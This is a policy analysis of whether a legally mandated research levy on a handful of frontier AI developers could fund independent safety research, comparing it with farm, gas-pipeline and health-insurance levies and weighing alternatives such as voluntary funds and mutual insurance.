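# Would a research levy work on frontier AI developers? How their case differs from industries that already pay one

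## What is a research levy, and does any exist for frontier AI?

A research levy is a charge that an industry must pay by law, with the money reserved for research. American cattle farmers, Australian grain growers, US health insurers and gambling operators in Britain all pay one. The usual reason is that research helps a whole industry, or the wider public, but no single company gains enough from it to fund it alone.

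Some people have suggested a similar levy for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The money would fund independent safety research, meaning work by people outside those companies on how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. But existing levies were developed for the cattle, gas and insurance industries, and AI companies differ from those industries in ways that affect nearly every part of a levy's design.

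### The parts of a levy

A levy has five parts. The payer owes the money. The levy base is the quantity used to calculate the bill, such as revenue, units sold or computing power, and the rate is the amount due per unit. The collector, often a tax office or a government department, takes in the money. The spender decides which research to fund. Under some levies, the spender is an arm's-length body, an organisation that receives industry money and awards grants without the payers choosing the projects. Under others, the industry largely decides what to fund.

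A company that can raise its prices by the amount of a levy passes the cost on to its customers. Otherwise, the levy comes out of its profits.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to fix the levy's rate or the total it raises. In a rate-first levy, income rises and falls with the base. In a budget-first levy, lawmakers divide the fixed total among the payers.

A research levy may well be a tax in legal form. The Australian government calls its farm levies a type of tax, and US health plans pay theirs on an excise tax return. Unlike general tax revenue, which a government can spend on anything, levy money is tied by law to a stated purpose. A cost-recovery fee also has a fixed purpose, but it pays for a regulator's running costs (its inspectors, lawyers and offices), not research. Companies in a voluntary pooled fund may well pay for the same research as under a levy, but any of them can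 stop paying when money is short or the findings are unwelcome.

### Four existing levies

US farmers pay "checkoffs", compulsory charges on farm products that fund promotion and research. The beef checkoff dates from 1986. Producers owe $1 a head each time they sell cattle, and importers pay a comparable amount through customs under federal regulations (eCFR). The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service, which oversees the scheme, puts collections at about $75 million and the number of farms with cattle at 882,692 in 2017. Half of each dollar generally stays in the state where the cattle were sold, according to the Montana Legislature's *Background Paper HJ52*. A committee of 20, half from the national board and half from the state councils, chooses the national projects. Research gets the smaller share of the national money. The spending lines in the Cattlemen's Beef Board's *2026 Beef Checkoff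 Program Funding* (2025) add up to about $38 million for the year to September 2026, including $9.3 million for research, some of which is for consumer surveys.

Australia's system is broader, and industries generally ask for their own levies. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *About the levy system* lists more than 110 levies and charges on over 70 farm, fishery and forestry products, each with its own base and rate. Growers, processors and exporters pay, usually through agents in the supply chain. The government processed 50,531 returns in 2013–14, according to the Parliament of Australia, but the exact number of payers is hard to determine because one agent's return can cover many farmers. Fifteen research and development corporations choose the research. According to the department's *Research and development corporations*, the agriculture minister appoints the boards of five,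 and the other ten are industry-owned companies with boards selected for expertise. The government matches 50% of most corporations' eligible research spending, up to 0.5% of the average value of the industry's production over three years. In 2013–14 producers contributed A$467 million and the government A$238 million. In 2024–25 the system paid out over A$1 billion, a total that includes marketing and biosecurity.

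The Gas Research Institute, a non-profit set up in 1976, was funded mainly by a surcharge on gas carried in interstate pipelines. This was a budget-first levy: the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates those pipelines, approved the institute's budget and the surcharge that would cover it. In 1992 the surcharge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a budget of $200 million, according to *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992). The pipeline companies that paid it were members of the institute and included most of the large ones. Another 88 were not members in 1997, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). The surcharge was compulsory for gas customers but not for pipelines, which could resign their membership. The institute chose its projects using a scoring formula and advisory groups, and FERC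 reviewed the programme.

The last precedent funds medical research. Health insurers, and employers that run their own health plans, owe a yearly fee for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds studies comparing one treatment with another. For plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, the fee is $3.84 multiplied by the average number of people covered, according to *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)*, guidance from the IRS, the US tax agency. The IRS gives no count of payers, but there must be thousands, since the fee applies to every insurer and self-insuring employer. PCORI decides what to fund. Public money supplements the fee here too. PolicyRisk's *§9511 Patient-centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, a summary of the statute, gives a fixed contribution of $275.5 million for 2020. The fee expires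 in 2029 unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2019.

### What the four have in common

Three of these levies have so many payers that losing any one hardly matters. The gas surcharge had far fewer, but it worked because FERC let pipelines add it to their regulated prices. The companies were only passing money from customers to the institute, so they had little reason to object.

That arrangement broke down from the late 1980s, when competition forced pipelines to offer discounts and many could no longer recover the full surcharge. They still owed the institute their share, so shareholders made up the difference. Two companies, ANR Pipeline and United Gas Pipeline, resigned. FERC then allowed pipelines to hand over only what they collected, which made the institute's income less secure. Its budget request for 1998 was down to $164.3 million, according to FERC's *Gas Research Institute;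 Notice of Annual Application* (1997). A settlement in 1998 phased the surcharge out by the end of 2004. When the institute's successor asked for a new one worth $48 million a year, FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) denied the request because the settlement had promised an end to compulsory funding. This history matters for AI because it shows that a levy with few payers can last for years if someone else reliably bears the cost, but becomes fragile once the payers bear it themselves and can leave.

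These levies are also charged on domestic activity, which a farmer or pipeline operator cannot easily move abroad. The PCORI fee is charged only for people living in the United States. The beef charge applies to imports as well as home-raised cattle, so foreign sellers gain no advantage from being abroad.

These bases also change slowly. The gas institute's successor planned on constant revenue for five years. The PCORI fee rises with projected health spending per person (IRS, *Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2025), but it still took twelve years to go from $2.00 to $3.84. Administrators can therefore plan a research programme several years ahead without a large surplus or a sudden shortfall.

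Counting is also fairly simple, because businesses already record numbers of cattle, volumes of gas and numbers of insured people. Some rules are still necessary. US regulations, for example, give insurers four ways to calculate their average number of covered people, though nobody disputes what a covered person is.

Finally, money is enough to get the research done. The Gas Research Institute had no laboratories of its own and contracted universities and others to do the work. Beef researchers can buy meat and run trials on it. The payers do not have to open their own premises or hand over a product that nobody else can supply.

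### How frontier developers differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most prominent frontier developers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX, as the leading AI companies and points out that none of the three makes a profit or pays federal corporate income tax. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, earn large profits from other businesses and from selling AI infrastructure. Several Chinese companies also train large models. Each law defines "frontier" differently, but a US levy would probably have fewer than ten payers, and two or three of them could easily owe most of the money. No regulator sets the price of AI services, so developers have no guarantee that they could pass the charge on to customers as the gas pipelines once did.

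Frontier AI developers' revenue has grown far faster than that of any of the older industries. It is usually measured as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. It had already tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025. In November, Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion in a filing that also warned of slower growth, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Sharp (2026), in *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, noted in early December that OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months at about $50 billion. The combined total is roughly $131 billion, more than four times the January level. Growth can also stop abruptly at one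 company while the other keeps growing rapidly, and with so few companies paying, both changes would immediately affect the income from a levy on revenue.

Spending on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is larger still. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Sharp gives the same figure for OpenAI and says the deals run to 2030. Both writers publish newsletters on technology or investing, and the totals are promises to spend over several years, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. If OpenAI spread its commitments evenly over four years, it would spend nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its present revenue. Levies based on revenue and on compute spending, the two obvious options, could therefore produce very different bills, and the ratio between them could change from year to year.

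Neither base is confined to one country, because developers sell over the internet and can rent data centres abroad. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water use could push companies to look for the lowest-tax jurisdiction and move computation offshore. Unlike a cattle levy, such a tax also requires deciding what counts as AI, which they show can be hard. A search engine, for example, uses electricity to produce results, and those results indirectly generate data for training models, so it is unclear whether that electricity use is AI-related.

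Research may need more than cash. An outside team might need more compute than most universities own. It might also need model access, which can range from permission to send a model questions to permission to inspect and retrain its internals. If a developer keeps its most capable model private, a grant cannot buy access unless the developer offers it. A levy for AI might therefore have to accept, or even require, in-kind contributions of compute, model access or staff time.

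### What the charges on AI pay for so far

Governments and politicians have proposed many charges on AI, but the money would generally go to purposes other than research. Faivre and Cen identify three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute costs and gains, and to fund oversight. They do not list research as a separate purpose. The charges in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, which both target frontier developers, are meant to fund oversight and are closer to cost-recovery fees than to research levies.

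Most of the larger proposals aim to share wealth or soften job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and place the shares in a public wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Another bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures, with contributions from technology companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to finance a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour (Hogg, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026).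 None of the 34 headings in Ramzanali's list is a charge reserved for safety research.

Oversight and research overlap somewhat. Faivre and Cen note that many proposed rules rely on methods for auditing and evaluating models that are still immature. A regulator that used its fee income to develop those methods would be paying for something close to safety research. But it could stop whenever its other duties became more pressing, because the law would not have set the money aside for this work.

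As of early December 2026, no research levy on frontier AI developers appears to be in force. No bill reserving money for independent safety research seems to have been reported in the news either, though a little-noticed proposal may exist. The table compares the conditions behind the existing levies with those such a bill would face.

| Feature | Existing levies | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
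|---|---|---|
| Number of payers | Very many (882,692 US cattle farms in 2017), except for gas pipelines | Probably fewer than ten in the US |
| Who bears the cost | Many small payers, or gas customers through regulated prices | Uncertain, since no regulator sets prices |
| Growth of the base | Slow enough for multi-year budgets | Combined OpenAI and Anthropic run rate up more than fourfold since January |
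| Location of the base | One country, with beef imports charged at the border | Sales and computing spread across countries |
| Unit | Cattle, gas volumes, insured people | No agreed unit; revenue, compute and model scale are candidates |
| What the research needs | Mainly money | Money, and often compute and model access |

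## Why compel developers to pay when there are so few of them?

Governments usually make research levies compulsory because the industry has too many members to organise itself. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, who could agree among themselves to share the cost of research, so the usual argument for a levy is much weaker. A better argument is based on the risks to people outside the industry, but it leads to a different kind of levy.

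### Why farmers need a levy

Australia's first industry levy, introduced in 1929, paid for research and marketing for wine grapes. According to *Towards Levyathan?* (2023), a study by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, growers had been reluctant to fund this work individually because they could not stop other growers from free-riding, or benefiting without paying.

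Mancur Olson, an American economist, turned the idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups often fail to provide things that all their members want, because one contribution makes little difference and members benefit whether they contribute or not. Small groups do better, especially if one member gains enough to pay for everything. The Productivity Commission's reasoning about levies is similar: two or three businesses can agree to fund research and check that everyone pays, but several hundred would find this much harder.

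A simple example shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose a research project costs c. It is worth B to an industry of n firms, which share the benefit equally, and E to people outside the industry. Then:

- One firm will pay for the project alone if B/n is at least c.
- The industry would vote for a levy if B is at least c, because each firm would pay c/n and gain B/n.
- Society as a whole gains if B + E is at least c.

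Suppose a project to deal with a crop disease costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to 3,000 farmers and nothing to anyone else. Each farmer gains $1,000, so no farmer would pay for the project alone. If they all contribute, each pays $333 and ends up $667 better off.

The farmers would vote for this levy, but they would probably never raise the money voluntarily. At least 1,000 of them would have to join before their own gains covered the cost, and up to 2,000 others would benefit for free. Each farmer also has little reason to make a small donation. If the benefits grow in proportion to the budget, an extra dollar is worth $3 to the industry but only a tenth of a cent to the farmer who gives it.

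A levy like this makes farmers pay for research that most of them want to fund anyway, as long as the others pay too, so it makes sense to let them vote on it. The Productivity Commission recommends checking whether payers support a levy, whether they can monitor the spending and whether they can vote regularly on continuing it. If they keep voting yes, the research is probably worth the money to them.

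### What changes with five developers

Now suppose the $1 million would pay for a tool that finds security flaws in AI models. The tool is worth $3 million to five developers, or $600,000 each. No developer would pay for it alone, but the five could sign a contract to pay $200,000 each, effective only once all five had signed. Each would come out $400,000 ahead.

Two developers could buy the tool for $500,000 each and still make a profit. If the benefits were unequal, a developer with 40% of them would gain $1.2 million and could buy the tool alone. Free-riding is still tempting, because a developer gets back only 60 cents for each dollar it contributes. But with five companies, the contributors can see who has refused to pay and keep the tool from them. A law might save some negotiation, but the developers could manage without one.

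A third project, also costing $1 million, would research how to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. This is worth $500,000 to the five developers together and $50 million to everyone else. Each developer would pay $200,000 and gain $100,000, so all five would refuse, even if they trusted each other completely. Nearly all the benefit is an externality, meaning that it goes to people outside the transaction. Free-riding is no longer the reason for refusing, since the industry as a whole does not want the research at that price.

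| | Crop disease | Security tool | Weapons research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (n) | 3,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit to the industry (B) | $3 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Benefit to outsiders (E) | None | None | $50 million |
| Net gain per firm if all pay | $667 | $400,000 | –$100,000 |
| Would the industry vote for a levy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it happen without a law? | Probably not | Yes, by contract | No |

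Real projects will often benefit both developers and outsiders. But most farm levies fund research on problems like the crop disease, while the strongest case for an AI levy is for research that mainly protects the public.

### Why the payers should not vote or choose the research

If developers could vote on a levy for the weapons research, they would reject it. If the levy passed anyway and they could choose the projects, they would spend the $1 million on the security tool. They would gain $3 million, and the public would miss out on research worth $50.5 million in total.

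Australia has had a milder version of this problem. The Productivity Commission's *Rural research and development corporations* (2011) concluded that the farm levy model did not serve broader rural research well. It recommended that a new government-funded body, Rural Research Australia, pay for such work, while most of the existing corporations concentrated on research that directly benefits their own industries. In the Commission's view, the levy deals with free-riding among farmers, and the government matches it because some of the benefits go to the wider community.

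The Commission's 2023 study lists separate questions for the two kinds of levy. The questions about payer support and regular votes appear only in the list for research that benefits the industry. For a levy on an industry that harms outsiders, governments should ask whether the industry causes the harm, whether others do too, whether firms would pay less if they did less harm, and whether using general tax revenue would be cheaper.

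Harm from AI is a fairly good reason to charge frontier developers a research levy. They create the models, although they share responsibility with the people who misuse them and the companies that deploy them badly. The levy should also be cheap to collect. Australia's Major Bank Levy has only five payers and raises more than A$1.4 billion a year. Collecting it costs the tax office about one cent per A$100, compared with an average of 92 cents for farm levies. The bank levy does not fund research, but it shows that a charge is easier to collect when there are few payers.

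Two developers with the same revenue would pay the same revenue-based levy, even if one was careful and the other reckless. The levy would fund research but give neither of them a reason to take more care. The Commission would class it as a tax rather than a price on harm.

The externality also does not determine who should pay, since taxpayers could fund the weapons research and still gain far more than it cost. The reason to charge developers instead is that their products create the need for the research. It seems fair for them and their customers to pay for it, and the price of AI would then include more of its cost to society.

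### How much do developers gain from safety research?

The example's $500,000 is invented, and developers may gain much more from real safety research. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much of this research improves established techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers have refined this technique extensively and still rely on it, presumably because it makes their products more useful as well as safer. Customers can also compare models for everyday faults such as made-up facts, so a developer that neglects these faults may lose business.

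Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. As Trout argues, a comparable AI accident could damage every developer, including those uninvolved. This shared risk makes research on preventing disasters more valuable to the industry, so some projects that look like the weapons research may be closer to the security tool.

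A company cannot lose more than it has. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that an AI system might help someone spread a more destructive virus. No developer could pay for that much damage, so the victims would bear most of it.

Suppose a research project would reduce the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in a million. The project would be worth $16 million to society. If all the developers together had $2 trillion to lose, it would be worth only $2 million to them. They would have good reason to fund it if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $5 million. Developers acting in their own interests can therefore have reason to fund quite a lot of safety research and still leave out many projects that the public should want.

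Competition makes this worse. Friedman describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all developers might prefer to put more effort into safety, but each fears that rivals will pull ahead if it moves staff and computing power away from improving its models. The pressure against safety work is probably greatest for exploratory research, such as work on entirely new ways of building AI that would be safe by design, because the costs come early, success is uncertain and rivals can easily copy the ideas. Trout strongly suspects that developers do too little of this work, but he argues from economic theory and does not measure the shortfall.

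The private benefits are a good reason to limit what a levy pays for. The Productivity Commission argued in its *Submission to the Rural Research and Development Council* (2011) that public money should support only valuable research that would not happen otherwise. Research funded by an AI levy should probably meet the same standard. Work on better training methods for commercial chatbots would rarely qualify, while research on rare disasters often would.

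### How much spending could the risk justify?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much society should spend to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

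His method uses the value US government agencies place on a human life when they assess safety rules, typically about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). This holds even if the calculation counts only people already alive and ignores future generations.

Jones then has to account for how well the spending works. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk, which arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

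s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls if spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. Jones puts V at 180 or more, because $10 million is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

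The full model also allows for diminishing returns and for a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything. N people each spend x, α measures how effective their spending is, and φ is the share of the risk that spending could eventually remove. In the main version, δ₀ is 1%, half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

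The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population. Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

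The model gives no reason to spend anything if only 10% of the risk is removable instead of 50%, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged. There is little evidence on how well safety spending works, and Jones listed this as an open question in the slides for a July 2025 talk. The random runs do not supply that evidence, because Jones chose the ranges himself, so his results do not establish a 33% chance that the spending is worthless.

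Jones's estimates don't give a target for a levy either. One per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than twice the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimates also cover anything that reduces the risk, not just research. His model is more useful for judging a small programme. Because returns diminish, the first few billion dollars do the most good, and some spending was worthwhile in about two thirds of the model's runs. The benefit is the survival of the whole population, so nearly all of it goes to people outside the AI companies.

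Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He does not answer the question. In the slides, he includes the question under the broader problem of making AI companies take account of the risks they impose on others. A chip tax might help by making risky activity more expensive and by paying for research. But a low tax might raise plenty of money for research without changing what developers do.

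### What could developers do without a levy?

Because there are so few developers, they could set up a common fund or insure each other, which thousands of farmers could not do.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the outside experts who assess each company's models. At present, many assessors are small organisations that may depend on the companies they assess. The paper compares their position to that of Enron's auditor, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

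The fund is a real-world version of the security tool. Companies gain something from credible assessments, the amounts are small for them, and a few could start without waiting for the rest. Companies would also no longer pay their assessors directly, which is a considerable improvement. But the fund would pay for checks on particular models, and research on new safety methods would need other funding. If five companies joined, the fund would have between $50 million and $250 million.

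Any company could also refuse to join. The remaining members could carry on, as the two developers in the example could, but they would also be helping their rival, which would benefit from public trust in AI without having paid towards it. The members could keep their findings to themselves, but safety research is usually more valuable to the public if everyone can use it. The company that most needs outside scrutiny may also be the least willing to pay for it.

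Competition law is a further difficulty, because it generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or output. Sharing research costs is much less suspicious, but if the members also agreed to delay certain models, regulators might see an attempt to restrict supply. Koivula and Tlaie think that an independent administrator would help with such concerns. That seems reasonable if the fund only hires assessors, but an administrator would be less reassuring if the fund began to influence when companies released their products.

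*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious option, a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. It appeared in September in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Rajiv Dattani and his two co-authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in insurers playing a larger role.

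*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version. A mutual is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, so frontier developers would in effect cover each other's catastrophic losses. This gives them a reason to fund shared research. In a January 2026 post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout explains the principle with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner gets no reward for that. A company that insures the whole street saves money on all the houses. Similarly, an insurer that covered all five developers would gain the full $3 million from the security tool and would be willing to pay $1 million for it.

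The model for this is the American nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, conduct research and spread good practice. They also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. According to Trout, INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once forced out two top executives at a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. The leak would have put much less pressure on the owner if the regulator could not revoke licences. The industry also needed a serious accident before it organised itself, even though another insurer already covered the operators' liability.

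Insurance would not make developers account for all the harm to outsiders either. Trout suggests that developers should carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. In the earlier example, reducing the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in a million would save the insurer only $2,000 on average on a $2 billion policy. The developers that own the mutual would also want to protect their own companies, but the example already counted that benefit. The mutual would therefore have much stronger reasons to prevent accidents costing a few billion dollars than the worst ones.

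Nuclear insurance covers larger losses in layers. Trout and colleagues describe about $500 million from ordinary insurers, then about $13 billion from the industry collectively, with the government responsible for the rest. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could make its support conditional on safety requirements or payments. Friedman would instead make all frontier developers jointly liable for damage that one of them could not afford. Each company would then benefit from sharing its safety tools, and the group might form a mutual to manage the risk. This would need a new law, though, and victims would still not be fully compensated if the damage exceeded what the whole industry could pay.

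A mutual would probably need a law as well. Trout does not expect one to form on its own, and thinks the largest companies would prefer to insure themselves through their subsidiaries. He would require a few frontier developers to buy catastrophe cover and would not let those subsidiaries provide it. If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government would make the insurance industry offer cover, probably at a higher price. He also argues that a mutual with official approval could avoid trouble with competition law when it set safety rules.

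In practice, this would force developers to pay for joint research through their insurance premiums. They would also own the insurer, so it would be a poor substitute for an independent body if the research might embarrass them. Trout accepts that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to their customers' existing products. Some of the exploratory work that developers are most likely to neglect would still need public money or a levy.

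## Can a research fund rest on a handful of fast-growing companies?

Exploratory research can take years, so it needs a funder with a steady income. A levy on frontier developers might not provide that income, because most of the money could come from two or three companies whose revenue can triple in a year or stall within weeks.

### When one company pays 40%

Suppose five developers together pay $100 million a year into a research fund, and the largest pays $40 million. Real shares could be even more uneven. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. If only those two paid, Anthropic would owe about 63% of a levy on revenue, although the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. The US beef checkoff, by contrast, collects about $85 a year per cattle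 farm on average, so its budget barely changes when one farm closes.

Suppose also that the fund pays for four-year projects in equal yearly instalments and starts the same number each year. Existing projects then take up $75 million of each year's budget. If the largest payer goes bankrupt or stops developing frontier models, a rate-first levy brings in only $60 million, which leaves the fund $15 million short before it makes any new awards. Under a budget-first levy, the other four companies must cover the missing $40 million. Their bills rise by two thirds, so a company that owed $15 million now owes $25 million and has more reason to leave too.

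The fund may recover some of the lost income. If half of the failed company's revenue moves to the other four developers, a rate-first fund recovers $20 million. Customers who switch to free models and run them on their own computers bring in no levy income.

Some likely payers also depend on investors to keep operating. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. The company expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At that rate, the money would last just under three years. A 0.1% levy would cost OpenAI about $50 million a year, too little to affect its survival, but the fund's income would depend on investors continuing to fund the company.

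Mergers cause different problems. If the largest payer bought a rival that owed $20 million, the fund would still receive $100 million, but 60% would come from one company. If the law capped each company's bill at $40 million, the merged company would pay $20 million less than the two had paid separately. A developer can also join a much larger group, as xAI did with SpaceX. Officials would then have to work out how much of the group's revenue came from AI, and the group would have a reason to report as little AI revenue as possible.

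A large payer could also go to court. If it withheld $40 million a year during a three-year case, $120 million would be in dispute. Even if the company kept paying, the fund could not safely spend money it might have to return. A $5 million lawsuit would be worth bringing for a one-in-eight chance of saving one year's bill. A farmer with $85 at stake has no such incentive, but farm levies also have some large payers. United Foods, an American mushroom producer, refused to pay a compulsory charge that mainly funded advertising, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2001. That case was about free speech, and a research charge would raise different legal questions.

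A large payer has bargaining power even if it never carries out any of these threats. The fund's managers have to consider the possible loss of 40% of their income before they approve research that might embarrass the company. The company could press for a friendlier research agenda, a say in appointments or a delay before publication. A single cattle farmer has no such influence. The Gas Research Institute had so few payers that departures mattered. After two pipeline companies resigned, the regulator eased the payment rules for the others.

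A budget-first levy would weaken this bargaining power, because a discount for one company would raise its rivals' bills and they would probably object. Under a rate-first levy, a discount would only reduce the fund's income. Public funding would also help. If the government added $100 million, the largest company's share would drop to 20%.

Capping any one company's share of contributions is less attractive. Reducing the largest payer's share from 40% to 25% without charging the others more would mean halving that company's bill, which would leave the fund with $80 million. The largest developer would then pay half the rate of its smaller rivals.

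### Fixed rates and fixed budgets under fast growth

A rate of 0.1% on combined revenue of $100 billion raises $100 million. Assuming revenue triples each year, the table compares this rate-first levy with a budget-first levy of $100 million. The effective rate is the share of revenue that the companies pay.

| Year | Combined revenue | Income from a 0.1% rate-first levy | Effective rate of a $100 million budget-first levy |
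|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |
| 2 | $300 billion | $300 million | 0.033% |
| 3 | $900 billion | $900 million | 0.011% |

The rate-first fund becomes nine times larger in two years, even if there isn't nine times as much research worth funding. The budget-first fund can plan ahead, but the companies' effective rate falls to a ninth of what it was. New York's budget-first charge on frontier developers pays for oversight, and a regulator's costs don't necessarily triple when sales do. Research needs are harder to predict. If the risks grow with the industry, $100 million may soon be too little. The same amount may also buy less research each year, because developers compete with independent researchers for staff and compute.

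The assumption that revenue triples is not extreme. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's almost tripled over the same period. But quarter-over-quarter growth varied widely. Anthropic's fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. A 0.1% levy on the two companies would have raised about $10 million in the first quarter of 2026, $18 million in the second and $27 million in the third.

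Then OpenAI's growth paused. Forlini reports that by the end of November its annualised revenue was roughly 20% below its own expectations. The poor reception of a single model, GPT-6.2, contributed to the shortfall. A fund relying on OpenAI's internal forecasts would have expected about $62 million a year from the company but received $50 million.

A budget-first levy would have protected the fund from that shortfall, but it makes individual companies' bills less predictable. If OpenAI and Anthropic had shared a $100 million levy in proportion to their quarterly revenue, OpenAI's yearly bill would have dropped from about $54 million in the first quarter to $37 million in the third, even though its revenue grew by about 76%, because Anthropic's grew much faster. These swings would complicate the companies' accounting but hardly affect their finances, since even the larger bill, Anthropic's,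 would be less than 0.1% of its revenue.

### Could researchers use the money?

AI safety researchers could probably make good use of $100 million a year. Whether they could use $900 million is much less certain.

About 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical projects. These rough counts rely heavily on organisations' staff pages and probably miss some people who work on safety part-time at AI companies. If each extra researcher costs $500,000 a year, including compute and overheads, the fund could pay for 200 more with $100 million, or 1,800 more with $900 million. The larger number is three times the technical workforce of 2025. At its recent growth rate of about 21% a year, that workforce would take more than seven years to add 1,800 people.

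Beginners are plentiful. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are harder to find, and each can train only a few people at a time.

Voluntary funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation and the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice and include policy work and training, and many of the figures are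 estimates. But they suggest that a $100 million levy would add about 5% to expected 2026 funding, and a $900 million levy about 50%.

The fund would also need people to choose projects. In March 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the organisation. At $30 million each, a $900 million fund would need 30 grantmakers, at least half of the estimated number in the world. The post says that each hire the organisation doesn't make usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

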